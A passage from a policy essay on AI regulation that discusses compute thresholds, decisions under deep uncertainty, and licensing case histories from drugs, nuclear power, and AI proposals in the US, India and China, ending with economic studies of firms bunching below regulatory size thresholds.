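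The ratio also depends on the duty that the threshold triggers. The developer of a harmless model loses a few days if it must file a short report, but could lose months of sales if it must wait for a licence. A threshold for reporting should therefore have a generous margin on the low side, and one for licensing should have a smaller margin or none, so a bill that uses a single number for both will get at least one of them wrong.

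All this assumes that the legislature is as likely to lower the number as to raise it. If companies bargain harder than safety campaigners, the adopted threshold will tend to be higher than the one requested. Suppose it is higher by an average of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of two. A drafter who still asks for 3.8 × 10^25 then has a 40 per cent chance of ending up with a threshold that is too high. To bring that chance back to 20 per cent, the drafter has to lower the request by another 0.3 orders of magnitude, to about 1.9 × 10^25, which is 0.72 orders of magnitude below the ideal.

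### Padding a request

Correcting for bargaining is less safe than correcting for random error, because opponents can respond. Suppose the legislature tends to adopt the midpoint between the two sides' requests on a logarithmic scale, plus the same random error, and the companies ask for 10^27. For the midpoint to fall at 3.8 × 10^25, the safety campaigners have to ask for about 1.4 × 10^24, a seventieth of what they want. If the companies anticipate this and ask for 10^28, the campaigners have to divide their request by another ten. Both sides can continue this indefinitely without either gaining anything.

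Padding also damages the campaigners' credibility. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price estimates, a run of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP cost about $1 million, so campaigners would be publicly asking for duties on university laboratories and small start-ups that they don't want to regulate. Opponents would quote the request for years. If legislators learn that the campaigners routinely ask for a lower threshold than they want, they will raise the next one they are given, even if it wasn't padded.

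A margin for the unequal harms of the two errors doesn't have this problem, provided that the drafter explains it. The drafter can defend asking for 3.8 × 10^25, even to a hostile reader, by saying that missing a dangerous model is worse than checking a harmless one. But asking for 1.4 × 10^24 because legislators are expected to split the difference only works if they don't learn the reason. Campaigners should probably include the correction for unequal harms and leave out most of the correction for bargaining, at least if they expect to face the same legislators again.

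The calculation also treats companies as passive, although firms in other fields adjust their behaviour to stay below thresholds. It covers a single decision, but a threshold can stay wrong for years. Brundage and colleagues want any threshold that triggers audits to be changeable because AI moves so fast. They think tying the threshold to the passage of time would still require judgement, because a slowdown in general capability scores could leave very few systems covered and a speed-up could have the opposite effect.

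### Choosing a policy without probabilities

Drafters rarely know the standard deviation of a legislature's error, and the probability that the next government will dismantle an agency is even harder to estimate. Economists call this *deep uncertainty*, meaning that no one can assign a probability distribution to the possibilities. Decision theory offers less help when the probabilities are unknown. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that there is near-consensus on only one step, discarding any option that another option matches in every case and beats in at least one. After that, there are several reasonable ways to choose and no single best one.

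One model is *minimax regret*. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result that any available choice would have produced in the same circumstances. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table below shows invented percentages of some harm that each policy prevents, with regrets in brackets.

| Policy | Expert agency | Understaffed agency | Hostile government | Largest regret |
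|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence: no release of any model until it passes a capability test | 90 (0) | 20 (25) | 5 (20) | 25 |
| Compute threshold: compulsory safety testing above it | 70 (20) | 45 (0) | 15 (10) | 20 |
| Reporting: developers publish safety practices and incidents | 40 (50) | 35 (10) | 25 (0) | 50 |

A drafter who assumes that an expert agency will apply the rule will choose the licence. One who uses minimax regret will choose the compute threshold, whose largest regret is 20. One who wants the best result in the worst case will choose reporting, which still prevents 25 per cent of the harm under a hostile government because journalists and investors can read the reports. If the two bad cases are equally likely, the licence has the highest average only when the chance of an expert agency is above about 47 per cent. That figure may be the most useful result of the exercise,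 since people who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below one half.

Researchers have used the method mostly outside AI. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the economy and the climate, describes applications to climate policy and agricultural research investment. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) created 100 model structures from the published literature, used them to generate candidate policies, and ranked those policies by their largest regret across possible futures. As its title indicates, planning for model error led to faster emissions cuts. Allowing for uncertainty can therefore lead to a stronger policy, as in this study, or a milder one, as in Brainard's reasoning, so it does not by itself determine how strict an AI law should be.

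Worst-case methods can also favour blunt rules. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models a regulator who doesn't know how a developer learns about the safety of its own technology. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a fixed tax combined with a hard quota on the activity. The quota protects against a developer who becomes slightly too optimistic and carries on. If the regulator also learns, the quota should change, but only in response to the regulator's own beliefs about safety. This result gives some support for crude limits, but a hard quota is useful only if somebody enforces it, and a weak or hostile agency may not.

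### Which cases go on the list

The result of a regret table depends on which cases it lists, and Dominitz and Manski stress that the decision maker has to specify these in advance. The table above leaves out the possibility that dangerous models will need little computation. Suppose that in this case, with a competent agency, the licence prevents 60 per cent of the harm, reporting 30 and the compute threshold 10. The threshold's largest regret rises to 50 while the licence's stays at 25, so adding this one case changes the minimax regret choice to the licence.

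The result also depends on which policies are compared. In the original three cases, we can add a ban on frontier training that prevents all the harm under an expert agency and none otherwise. The ban's largest regret is 45, so the method rejects it. But it raises the best available result under an expert agency from 90 to 100, which increases the threshold's largest regret to 30 and leaves the licence's at 25. The licence is now selected because of an option that nobody would choose. An advocate who understands this can change which policy is selected by proposing a suitable alternative that has no chance of being chosen itself.

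*Robust decision making* is a looser method that handles some of these problems better. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, propose examining a vast range of plausible futures and designing near-term strategies, often adaptive ones, that do acceptably well across them. Analysts run a candidate policy through many combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions under which it fails, then revise it to deal with them and run it again. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast this approach with the usual practice of making a single best estimate of the future.

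In the table, the compute threshold does badly when small models are dangerous, so an analyst might add a second trigger based on test results. If that raised the harm prevented in this case from 10 to 40 per cent, the threshold's largest regret would return to 20 and it would again beat the licence. The analyst would then have a better policy as well as a ranking of the existing ones.

Someone still has to choose which futures are plausible. In an online discussion of *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a supporter of these methods concedes that the choice is open to the charge of being arbitrary, that the charge is justified, and that wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, but says researchers have ways of selecting relevant scenarios, which they combine with judgement. Involving more people in the selection may help. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making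 under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants experts, decision makers and the public to deliberate together using several models. For an AI bill, that would mean inviting its opponents to add cases. Companies would presumably add an agency that takes a year to approve a harmless model, and campaigners would add one that approves everything. Sponsors who had considered only an expert agency would then have to show how their bill performs under both.

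## Case histories of licensing: medicines, nuclear power and AI

Bad administration damages licensing and reporting laws differently, because only a licensing law makes a developer wait for officials before releasing a model. Under a reporting law, the developer files its report and carries on. If nobody at the agency reads the report, the government learns nothing, but the report stays on file for a later official or a court. A developer that needs a licence has to apply, wait for officials to check that the application is complete, answer their questions about the evidence and obtain a signed decision, so a delay at any step delays the release.

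Suppose a licensing office can decide ten applications a year and receives twelve. The backlog grows by two a year, so after five years a new applicant waits a year before review begins. An official who is hostile to the technology can cause the same delay by repeatedly asking for one more study, without issuing a refusal that a court could overturn. In a *captured* office, which has come to serve the companies it regulates, officials approve every application, and customers may take approval as proof that somebody checked. A captured office that only collects reports has no approvals to give, and if the law makes the reports public, outsiders can read the ones it ignores.

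Legislators can influence which failure is more likely by deciding what happens if the agency does nothing. American drug law has used two different rules. Under one, an application succeeds unless officials object by a deadline, so an overloaded agency approves applications it hasn't reviewed. Under the other, the applicant has to wait for a positive decision, and unreviewed applications are blocked.

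### Drug approval before and after 1962

Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer sent evidence of a new drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and could start selling it after sixty days unless the agency rejected the application. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market because its maker had not tested it adequately. In other countries, it caused severe birth defects. But the law hardly controlled drugs still being tested. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) reports that 1,200 American doctors had received over 2.5 million "experimental" thalidomide tablets. About 20,000 patients took them, and ten women among those patients had babies with deformities.

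Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Manufacturers now needed the FDA's permission to test a drug on people, had to show that it was effective as well as safe, and could not sell it until the agency approved it. Applications became much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the amendments had cost. He used the earlier relationship between demand and innovation to predict that about 41 new drugs a year would have appeared without them. Only 16 a year did, roughly 60 per cent fewer. He also looked for evidence of the waste that the amendments were meant to prevent. If doctors had been prescribing useless drugs before 1962, demand for those drugs should have fallen as doctors learned that they did not work, but it hardly fell. Peltzman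 therefore estimated the benefit of keeping out ineffective drugs at only about $100 million a year, against losses of $300 million to $400 million from reduced innovation and information, and another $50 million from weaker competition.

FDA officials replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, that the number of important ones had been stable for 22 years, and that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without limbs. The first point did not undermine Peltzman's argument, because his model already allowed for the earlier decline. He answered the second by saying that the agency's definition of importance was subjective and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson objected, more convincingly, that doctors often prescribe badly, so their purchases are a poor measure of a drug's worth.

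An economist working for a later government review thought the evidence was too weak for a firm conclusion about consumers' overall welfare. Research productivity also fell in Britain during the 1960s, though less steeply, so the amendments probably caused some but not all of the American decline. Peltzman's finding that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs looks sounder than his dollar figures.

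The pharmacologist William Wardell impressed the FDA more by naming particular drugs that were available in Britain but not in the United States. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Several of its staff told Seidman that a single official had been able to block them, and that this official distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* adds that the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain.

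Managers then moved some sceptical reviewers to other jobs, and consumer groups accused the managers of giving in to the industry. A government investigation in 1977 found that the managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods, but that drug companies did not dominate the agency. The managers had simply come to believe that the agency should approve drugs more readily. Within about ten years, critics had accused the same agency, under the same statute, of blocking too many drugs and of approving too many.

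Congress encouraged the FDA to refuse approval. The agency's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said it could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug. Patients injured by an approved drug can testify, but people rarely know that an unapproved drug would have helped them. Companies that AI thresholds needlessly cover are likely to press for looser ones, but an accident with identifiable victims might give an AI licensor the FDA's incentive to refuse approval.

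### User fees and accelerated approval

Congress reduced the delays mainly by funding more reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency agreed to time goals for its reviews. According to *Special FDA designations for drug development*, the goal is now ten months for an ordinary drug and six for one that promises a significant improvement. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covers all 1,355 new products that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022. The median review took 26.6 months before the 1992 act and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012.

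The fees also tied the agency financially to the companies. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors, puts the application fee at $100,000 in 1993 and almost $2.4 million in 2016. It also reports that the share of applications ending in approval rose from 60 per cent in the early 1990s to 80 per cent by 2000. Better applications or more lenient reviewers could explain the rise.

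*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reports that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, deadlines can make reviewers careless even when missing one doesn't trigger automatic approval.

The other repair was *accelerated approval*, also from 1992. It lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious illness on indirect evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, but the company must later confirm a real benefit to patients. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues count 133 such approvals by 2022. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* examined 32 drug uses that the FDA approved this way from 2009 to 2018 and found that 19 had moved to regular approval. Some of the other 13 may have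 needed more time, but meanwhile patients were taking drugs with unconfirmed benefits. A provisional licence for an AI model would have the same weakness.

These repairs depend on having enough staff and on leaders who don't interfere with the order of review. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had over 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, after a mass departure the year before. Marty Makary, its commissioner until May 2026, had created vouchers for very fast review of drugs that matched five national priorities. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the agency awarded 22 vouchers, none of them after Makary left, although the health department maintains that the pilot continues. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) describes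 the program as quietly shelved. A company planning its research around a voucher would have had to predict how long Makary would stay in office.

### How much did regulation add to the cost of reactors?

A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor in the United States applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The company can seek a construction permit first and an operating licence later, or a combined licence for both. NRC staff review the design and the site, a committee of outside experts advises on safety, and opponents can demand a hearing on specific objections.

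State and local governments can also stop a plant. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion building the Shoreham reactor, but county and state officials refused to help plan an evacuation. By the time the NRC granted a full operating licence in 1989, the utility had agreed to close the plant.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. In it, the White House contrasts the 133 completed reactors that the country authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the very few authorised since, and blames the decline on excessive caution at the NRC. Research on construction costs supports only part of this account.

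*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) splits the cost of American plants into components and traces why each became more expensive. Over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Labour productivity at recent plants was up to thirteen times lower than the industry had expected.

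These categories don't cleanly separate the cost of regulation from other costs. If inspectors demand more records for every weld, the cost appears under supervision. If the rules change halfway through construction, as they did at many plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, crews wait or do the work twice, and the cost appears as low productivity. The study therefore shows that safety requirements for the hardware were only part of the problem, but it can't isolate regulation's share as a single percentage.

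Comparisons between countries help a little in judging how licensing affected costs. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found much milder increases outside the United States, and falling costs in some countries and periods. All seven countries licensed their reactors, so the mere existence of licensing can't explain the larger American increase, though the way the United States licensed its reactors might.

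Delays can also occur after a licence is granted. The NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012, but they didn't start commercial operation until 2023 and 2024. By then, their designer, Westinghouse, had gone bankrupt and their cost had more than doubled to over $30 billion.

### Pressure on the nuclear regulator, 2024 to 2026

Congress told the NRC to license reactors faster in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The executive order went further by requiring a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months. It enforces this deadline by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can collect from applicants. If the NRC misses the deadline, the application isn't automatically approved, but the agency has to finish the review with less income. The NRC could also meet the deadline by quickly refusing an application, though an agency under orders to expand nuclear power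 is unlikely to prefer that.

Several new rules followed in the autumn of 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a schedule under which most hearings should end within about a year. Hearings used to follow the staff's technical review and often took years, but they will now run alongside it. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) covers another rule, which lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors if they explain how their own design and site differ. Neither rule lowers the safety standard applicants must meet. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a third, which limits the outside experts to new or especially important safety questions. This could save time, but somebody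 has to decide in advance which questions are important, and may leave out a problem that nobody has noticed yet.

A separate proposal does change a standard, because the NRC would replace it with a rule. In a September 2026 letter, senators objected to a plan to use fixed dose thresholds in place of the requirement that companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Companies would lose a reason to reduce doses already under the limit. The senators counted 47 regulations and 27 rulemakings in the whole overhaul, and doubted that the agency had assessed their combined effect on safety.

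The president has also put pressure on the regulator's staff and leaders. ExchangeMonitor's *Trump wants wide-ranging NRC overhaul within 18 months* (2025) reports that the White House told the NRC to restructure with the help of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. A year later the new chair, Ho Nieh, defended the agency's autonomy by saying that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026). Faster licensing may well be justified, but reactors take years to build and serious accidents are rare, so nobody will know for a long time whether the NRC has become more efficient or less careful.

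### The 2023 proposals to license AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objected that licensing only the largest models would leave out too much. Two months after Altman's testimony, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) set out how licensing might work. It did not recommend adopting licensing immediately, but said it might become warranted if models began to pose severe risks to public safety.

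They distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence resembles drug approval, but it comes too late if someone steals or leaks the model first, much as the 1938 drug law did little to control thalidomide while it was being tested. A development licence could cover the period before deployment by requiring strong security and a risk assessment before training. But it would have to depend on the company's practices rather than on tests of the model.

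In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent body that would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* supported a similar tiered system. Congress did not enact the framework, but a 2026 Senate draft again includes a power to block models.

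Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, treated licensing as an attempt at non-proliferation, as with nuclear weapons. They argued that it would fail because capable models keep getting cheaper to build, and that it would mainly benefit the companies already in the lead. Both are good arguments against a permanent ban on unlicensed models, but weaker ones against a delay. A licence that kept a dangerous capability out of general use for a year might give software companies time to fix the weaknesses that capability exploits, even if cheaper models later caught up. The benefit to incumbents is harder to answer, since drug approval also costs small companies relatively more.

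Other critics doubted that the government could run such a system. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warned that a new super-regulator would duplicate existing agencies, and preferred incident reports and outside audits because they need no drastic increase in government capacity. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) found that free-speech law might protect models to some degree without ruling out regulation. The government would also have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because it cannot take that interest away without a fair procedure.

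In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively on the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as requiring a minimum set of experiments and making the licence depend on the results. AI fits this approach poorly in several ways. A drug is a fixed molecule for a stated disease, whereas companies modify AI models and build them into other products, so it is hard to say what the licence covers. The harm from a drug falls mostly on the person who takes it, but AI can also harm people who never used it. Nobody can yet list all the harms that the experiments should test for.

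Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments learn from lighter forms of regulation while tests improve. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval regulation but also lists preparations that governments should make before applying it to frontier models. Belfield expects prior notification to develop into the kind of approval that governments require for rocket launches. In all three accounts, governments would learn from tests and reports before gaining the power to refuse approval.

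### India's two-week permission rule and China's filing system

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory did not say how much testing was enough or how to apply for permission. After developers protested, the minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar said it was meant for large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, though the text contained no such exemption. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and told platforms to label the output of such models as possibly unreliable.

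China has kept and expanded its system. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. This is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence because providers need a filing number to operate. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes that the regulator may take down services that have not filed, and that app stores must check that a service has filed before listing it. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment names 31 risks, many of them political, and requires at least 90 per cent of sampled answers to be acceptable.

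Companies had completed 64 filings by December 2023 and 302 by December 2024, as Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 at the end of 2025. The latest notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications that only call a filed model had completed a simpler local registration.

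These figures imply a rise from about 37 filings a month in 2025 to about 50 in 2026. Chinese officials have evidently not stopped everything. It is harder to tell whether they approve too easily, because the notice lists successful filings but not refusals, withdrawals or waiting times. The assessment concentrates on the content a service produces for the public, so a high count is weak evidence about risks such as cyberattacks.

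### Four differences between the systems

| System | Clarity of the approval test | If the agency does not decide | Who can override it | Whether mistakes are visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American medicines | Fairly clear: controlled trials for a stated use | The company waits; before 1962 it could sell after sixty days | Congress, the courts and the health secretary | Injuries often; missing drugs rarely |
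| American reactors | Detailed, but rules have changed during construction | The company waits, and under the 2025 order the NRC loses fee income | Congress, the courts and the president; states can block a plant in practice | Accidents yes; unbuilt plants rarely |
| India's first advisory | No stated test | No stated procedure or deadline | The ministry itself, which withdrew it | Never in use long enough to tell |
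| China's filings | Detailed on content | The service cannot lawfully open to the public | The central leadership | Only successful filings are public |

A clear test limits the harm a bad licensor can do, because an applicant who has passed can point to the result. It gives less protection when the test is easy to change, as the dispute over radiation doses shows. AI developers and regulators don't yet have an equivalent of the controlled drug trial, so an AI licensor would have to rely more on judgement, and its decisions would be easier to skew towards approval or refusal.

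The rule for missed deadlines could vary with the risk. An AI law might let a developer release a model if the regulator has not responded within sixty days and the model's test results were well below a danger level, but require signed approval for anything above that level. An overloaded office would then delay only the few riskiest models. The NRC's fee caps are a worse solution because they leave an agency that is already late with less money to catch up.

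Any elected government will want some power to override a licensor, and it probably should have one. The drug and nuclear cases suggest that the process for using that power should be slow and public. Makary's vouchers and Hanson's dismissal each needed only one person's decision, whereas the 1962 amendments needed a vote of Congress. Requiring licensors to publish refusals, waiting times and the reasons for each decision would help with errors that otherwise leave no victim to complain. China's notices would be far more informative if they included all three.

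These few cases are well known partly because people fought over them, so licensing systems that worked quietly for decades may be missing, as may some that collapsed early. The FDA and the NRC had long-established staff and budgets when their recent troubles began, which a new AI agency would not have. India's rule lasted two weeks, and independent evidence on China's system is scarce. No agency in these cases blocked the release of a frontier model because of a catastrophic risk, so they offer little guidance on whether a government would uphold such a decision against a company that its economy depended on.

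## Statistical studies of thresholds and reporting duties in other fields

Only a few agencies have licensed drugs or reactors, but thousands of banks, employers and factories have had to decide whether to cross a legal threshold, which gives economists enough cases to measure avoidance. To measure bunching, the excess of firms just below a threshold, they compare the number of firms there with the number they would expect if the law treated both sides alike. They usually estimate the expected number from an earlier period or from the pattern of firm sizes further from the threshold.

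### Banks that slow down before $10 billion

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run annual stress tests, which estimate their losses in a bad economy, to accept a cap on the fees they charge shops for debit card payments, and to answer to a new consumer protection agency. Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, examined banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets. In the five years or so before the Act, 48 per cent of the quarterly observations were below $10 billion, compared with 77 per cent in a similar period afterwards. The share of banks just below the threshold that went on to spend a full year above it fell from 15 to 7 per cent. Nothing similar happened between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion, so a general change in bank sizes is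 an unlikely explanation.

*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) used this kind of bunching to estimate what the duties cost. A bank that would otherwise have slightly more than $10 billion in assets can shrink to avoid the duties, or keep its size and bear them. The more it has to shrink, the more profit it loses. For the largest bank that chooses to shrink, the lost profit equals the cost of the duties. The amount of bunching shows how large that bank would have been without the duties.

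Let *s* be that bank's natural size divided by the threshold. In their model, the cost of the duties as a share of annual profits is

*τ* = 1 − (1 + ln *s*)/*s*.

If the bank's natural size is $11 billion, *s* is 1.1 and *τ* is 1 − 1.0953/1.1, or about 0.43 per cent. The paper's actual estimate at $10 billion is 0.41 per cent. At $50 billion, where the Act added stricter capital and liquidity rules and required a plan for winding up the bank if it failed, the estimate is a further 0.11 per cent.

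For small changes, *τ* is roughly half the square of the proportional reduction in size, because a firm near its most profitable size loses very little by being slightly smaller. A bank will therefore give up about 9 per cent of its assets to avoid duties that cost less than half a per cent of its profits. So heavy bunching does not show that a law is a heavy burden, since it may only mean that the law is easy to avoid.

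For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two sets of duties together cost 0.52 per cent of profits, or $4.16 million a year, about the salaries of 52 compliance officers. Surveys of banks put the cost at 1.8 to 9.9 per cent, roughly three to nineteen times as much. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflate these figures to win looser rules. To check their own method, they looked for costs at both thresholds before the Act, and at $20 billion and $40 billion, which are round numbers with no legal significance, and found none. After Congress loosened the rules in 2018, the estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion and almost vanished at $50 billion, though they had only a year of data after the change.

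The model's assumption that each bank chooses its size permanently is less convincing. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) found that banks slowed their growth as they approached $10 billion and then jumped past it by buying another bank. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Much of the bunching therefore came from banks delaying growth. The delay lowered their returns and led them to buy larger and riskier targets afterwards. If holding back growth costs a bank more than the model assumes, the duties must also cost more than it estimates. But the estimate would have to more than triple to match even the lowest survey figure.

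The New York Fed's economists also looked at $50 billion and $250 billion and found no systematic evidence either way, because only a handful of banks were near those thresholds. Alvero and colleagues produced an estimate at $50 billion by comparing the sizes of all banks above $40 billion over eight years with the sizes they assumed banks would have had without the law. They assumed those sizes would follow a *power law*, in which the number of banks falls by a constant proportion each time size doubles. The estimates barely changed when they assumed a different smooth curve, but with so few banks they had to make some assumption of this kind.

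### One large step or several smaller ones

In 2019 American regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion, each adding some of the duties. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026), a Cleveland Fed commentary, compared bank sizes before and after the change. Bunching below $50 billion declined, and banks became about twice as likely to grow past that size. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, more weakly, below $250 billion. The weaker bunching below $250 billion makes sense because a bank that passes $100 billion faces stress tests and liquidity rules for the first time, while one that passes $250 billion mostly faces stricter versions of rules it already follows. After the change, five banks still crossed $100 billion and four crossed $250 billion.

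This result gives some support for graduated steps over a single threshold, but it isn't a clean test because the regulators also removed duties from banks between $50 billion and $100 billion. Some of the improvement at $50 billion therefore came from deregulation and would have occurred without the new steps.

The formula from the earlier study suggests that splitting a threshold into four equal steps would by itself halve the total amount of duty avoided, if firms are evenly spread by size. Suppose a single step costs 0.4 per cent of profits, so that firms up to about 9 per cent above it shrink to avoid it. If the duties are instead divided into four equal steps at different sizes, each costing 0.1 per cent, firms will shrink by up to about 4.5 per cent at each step, half as far as before, because the cost depends on the square of the distance. With four steps to avoid instead of one,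 about twice as many firms will shrink, but each will avoid only a quarter of the duties.

Steps also add administrative work, which this arithmetic leaves out. *Over the Line*, a report for Congress (Labonte and Perkins, 2021), describes American bank thresholds that range from $48 million to $700 billion, which policymakers added one law at a time. Most are fixed in dollars, so inflation lowers them in real terms every year. If an AI law had four thresholds, an understaffed office would have to keep all four up to date, and lobbyists could attack each of them. Two might be a reasonable compromise, a lower one for reporting and a higher one for outside testing.

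### What banks cut to stay below $250 million

Avoiding a law's requirements can harm the people the law is meant to help. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages American banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods. A 1995 reform gave banks with less than $250 million in assets a simpler evaluation every five years. Larger banks faced three tests every two years and had to disclose where they lent to small businesses.

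Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, found bunching just below $250 million from 1996 to 2004 and none before the reform. They then compared banks with between $200 million and $250 million at the time of the reform with other banks of broadly similar size. Asset growth at the banks near the threshold fell by 4.4 percentage points relative to the others, mainly because they made fewer loans. These banks also became 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more likely to reject loan applications from the poorer areas the Act was meant to serve, even after allowing for local economic conditions. Other banks did not make up the difference.

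The Act as a whole still increased lending in those areas, according to most of the earlier research that Cespedes and colleagues review. The threshold reduced that benefit because loans count towards a bank's assets, and refusing loans is an easy way to stay small. Similarly, if an AI law's threshold counted the computation used for safety testing, a company close to the threshold could stay below it by testing less. Drafters should therefore check what a firm is likely to cut first to stay small, and leave it out of the total if the law is meant to encourage it.

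### French firms with 49 employees

Until reforms in the past decade, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and meet several other requirements. Tax records show a sharp peak in the number of firms at 49 employees and a drop at 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, estimated that the requirements cost the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, and that the cost to the whole economy was 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

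These large figures come mainly from the estimated effect on all larger firms, rather than from the peak at 49. The number of firms normally declines with size along a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Above 50 employees, the French line continued at a lower level. Garicano and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the requirements made all larger firms somewhat smaller, as a tax on every worker would. In their model, when French wages did not fall enough to offset the extra cost, the result was mostly unemployment. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained because they could hire at lower wages without having to meet the requirements.

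*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) gives a different explanation: many firms had evidently passed 50 employees and gone on declaring 49. The tax records contain the number of employees that each employer chose to declare. Recalculating firm size from social security records, which list every employee individually, removed both the peak at 49 and the drop at 50.

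Firms could easily get away with declaring a false size. Under the labour code, size was a full-time equivalent count over many months, adjusted for temporary and absent staff, and neither workers nor unions had the information to check it. False declarations on tax returns carried no substantial penalty. Whether a firm had a works council or a profit-sharing scheme depended on the size it had declared, even though the law did not use that figure.

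If Askenazy and colleagues are right, the threshold did much less economic damage than the earlier estimate implies, because a firm that misstates its size can keep growing, but it also protected fewer workers. Askenazy and colleagues report that supporters of a 2019 law softening the thresholds had cited the high cost estimates. The legislature may therefore have relaxed the requirements partly because it mistook evidence of weak enforcement for evidence of a heavy burden. The dispute could only arise because there was a second set of records that employers could not easily alter. An AI law that relies on developers' own figures for training computation would need a similar second source, such as the cloud provider's records.

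### Pollution that disappears from the register

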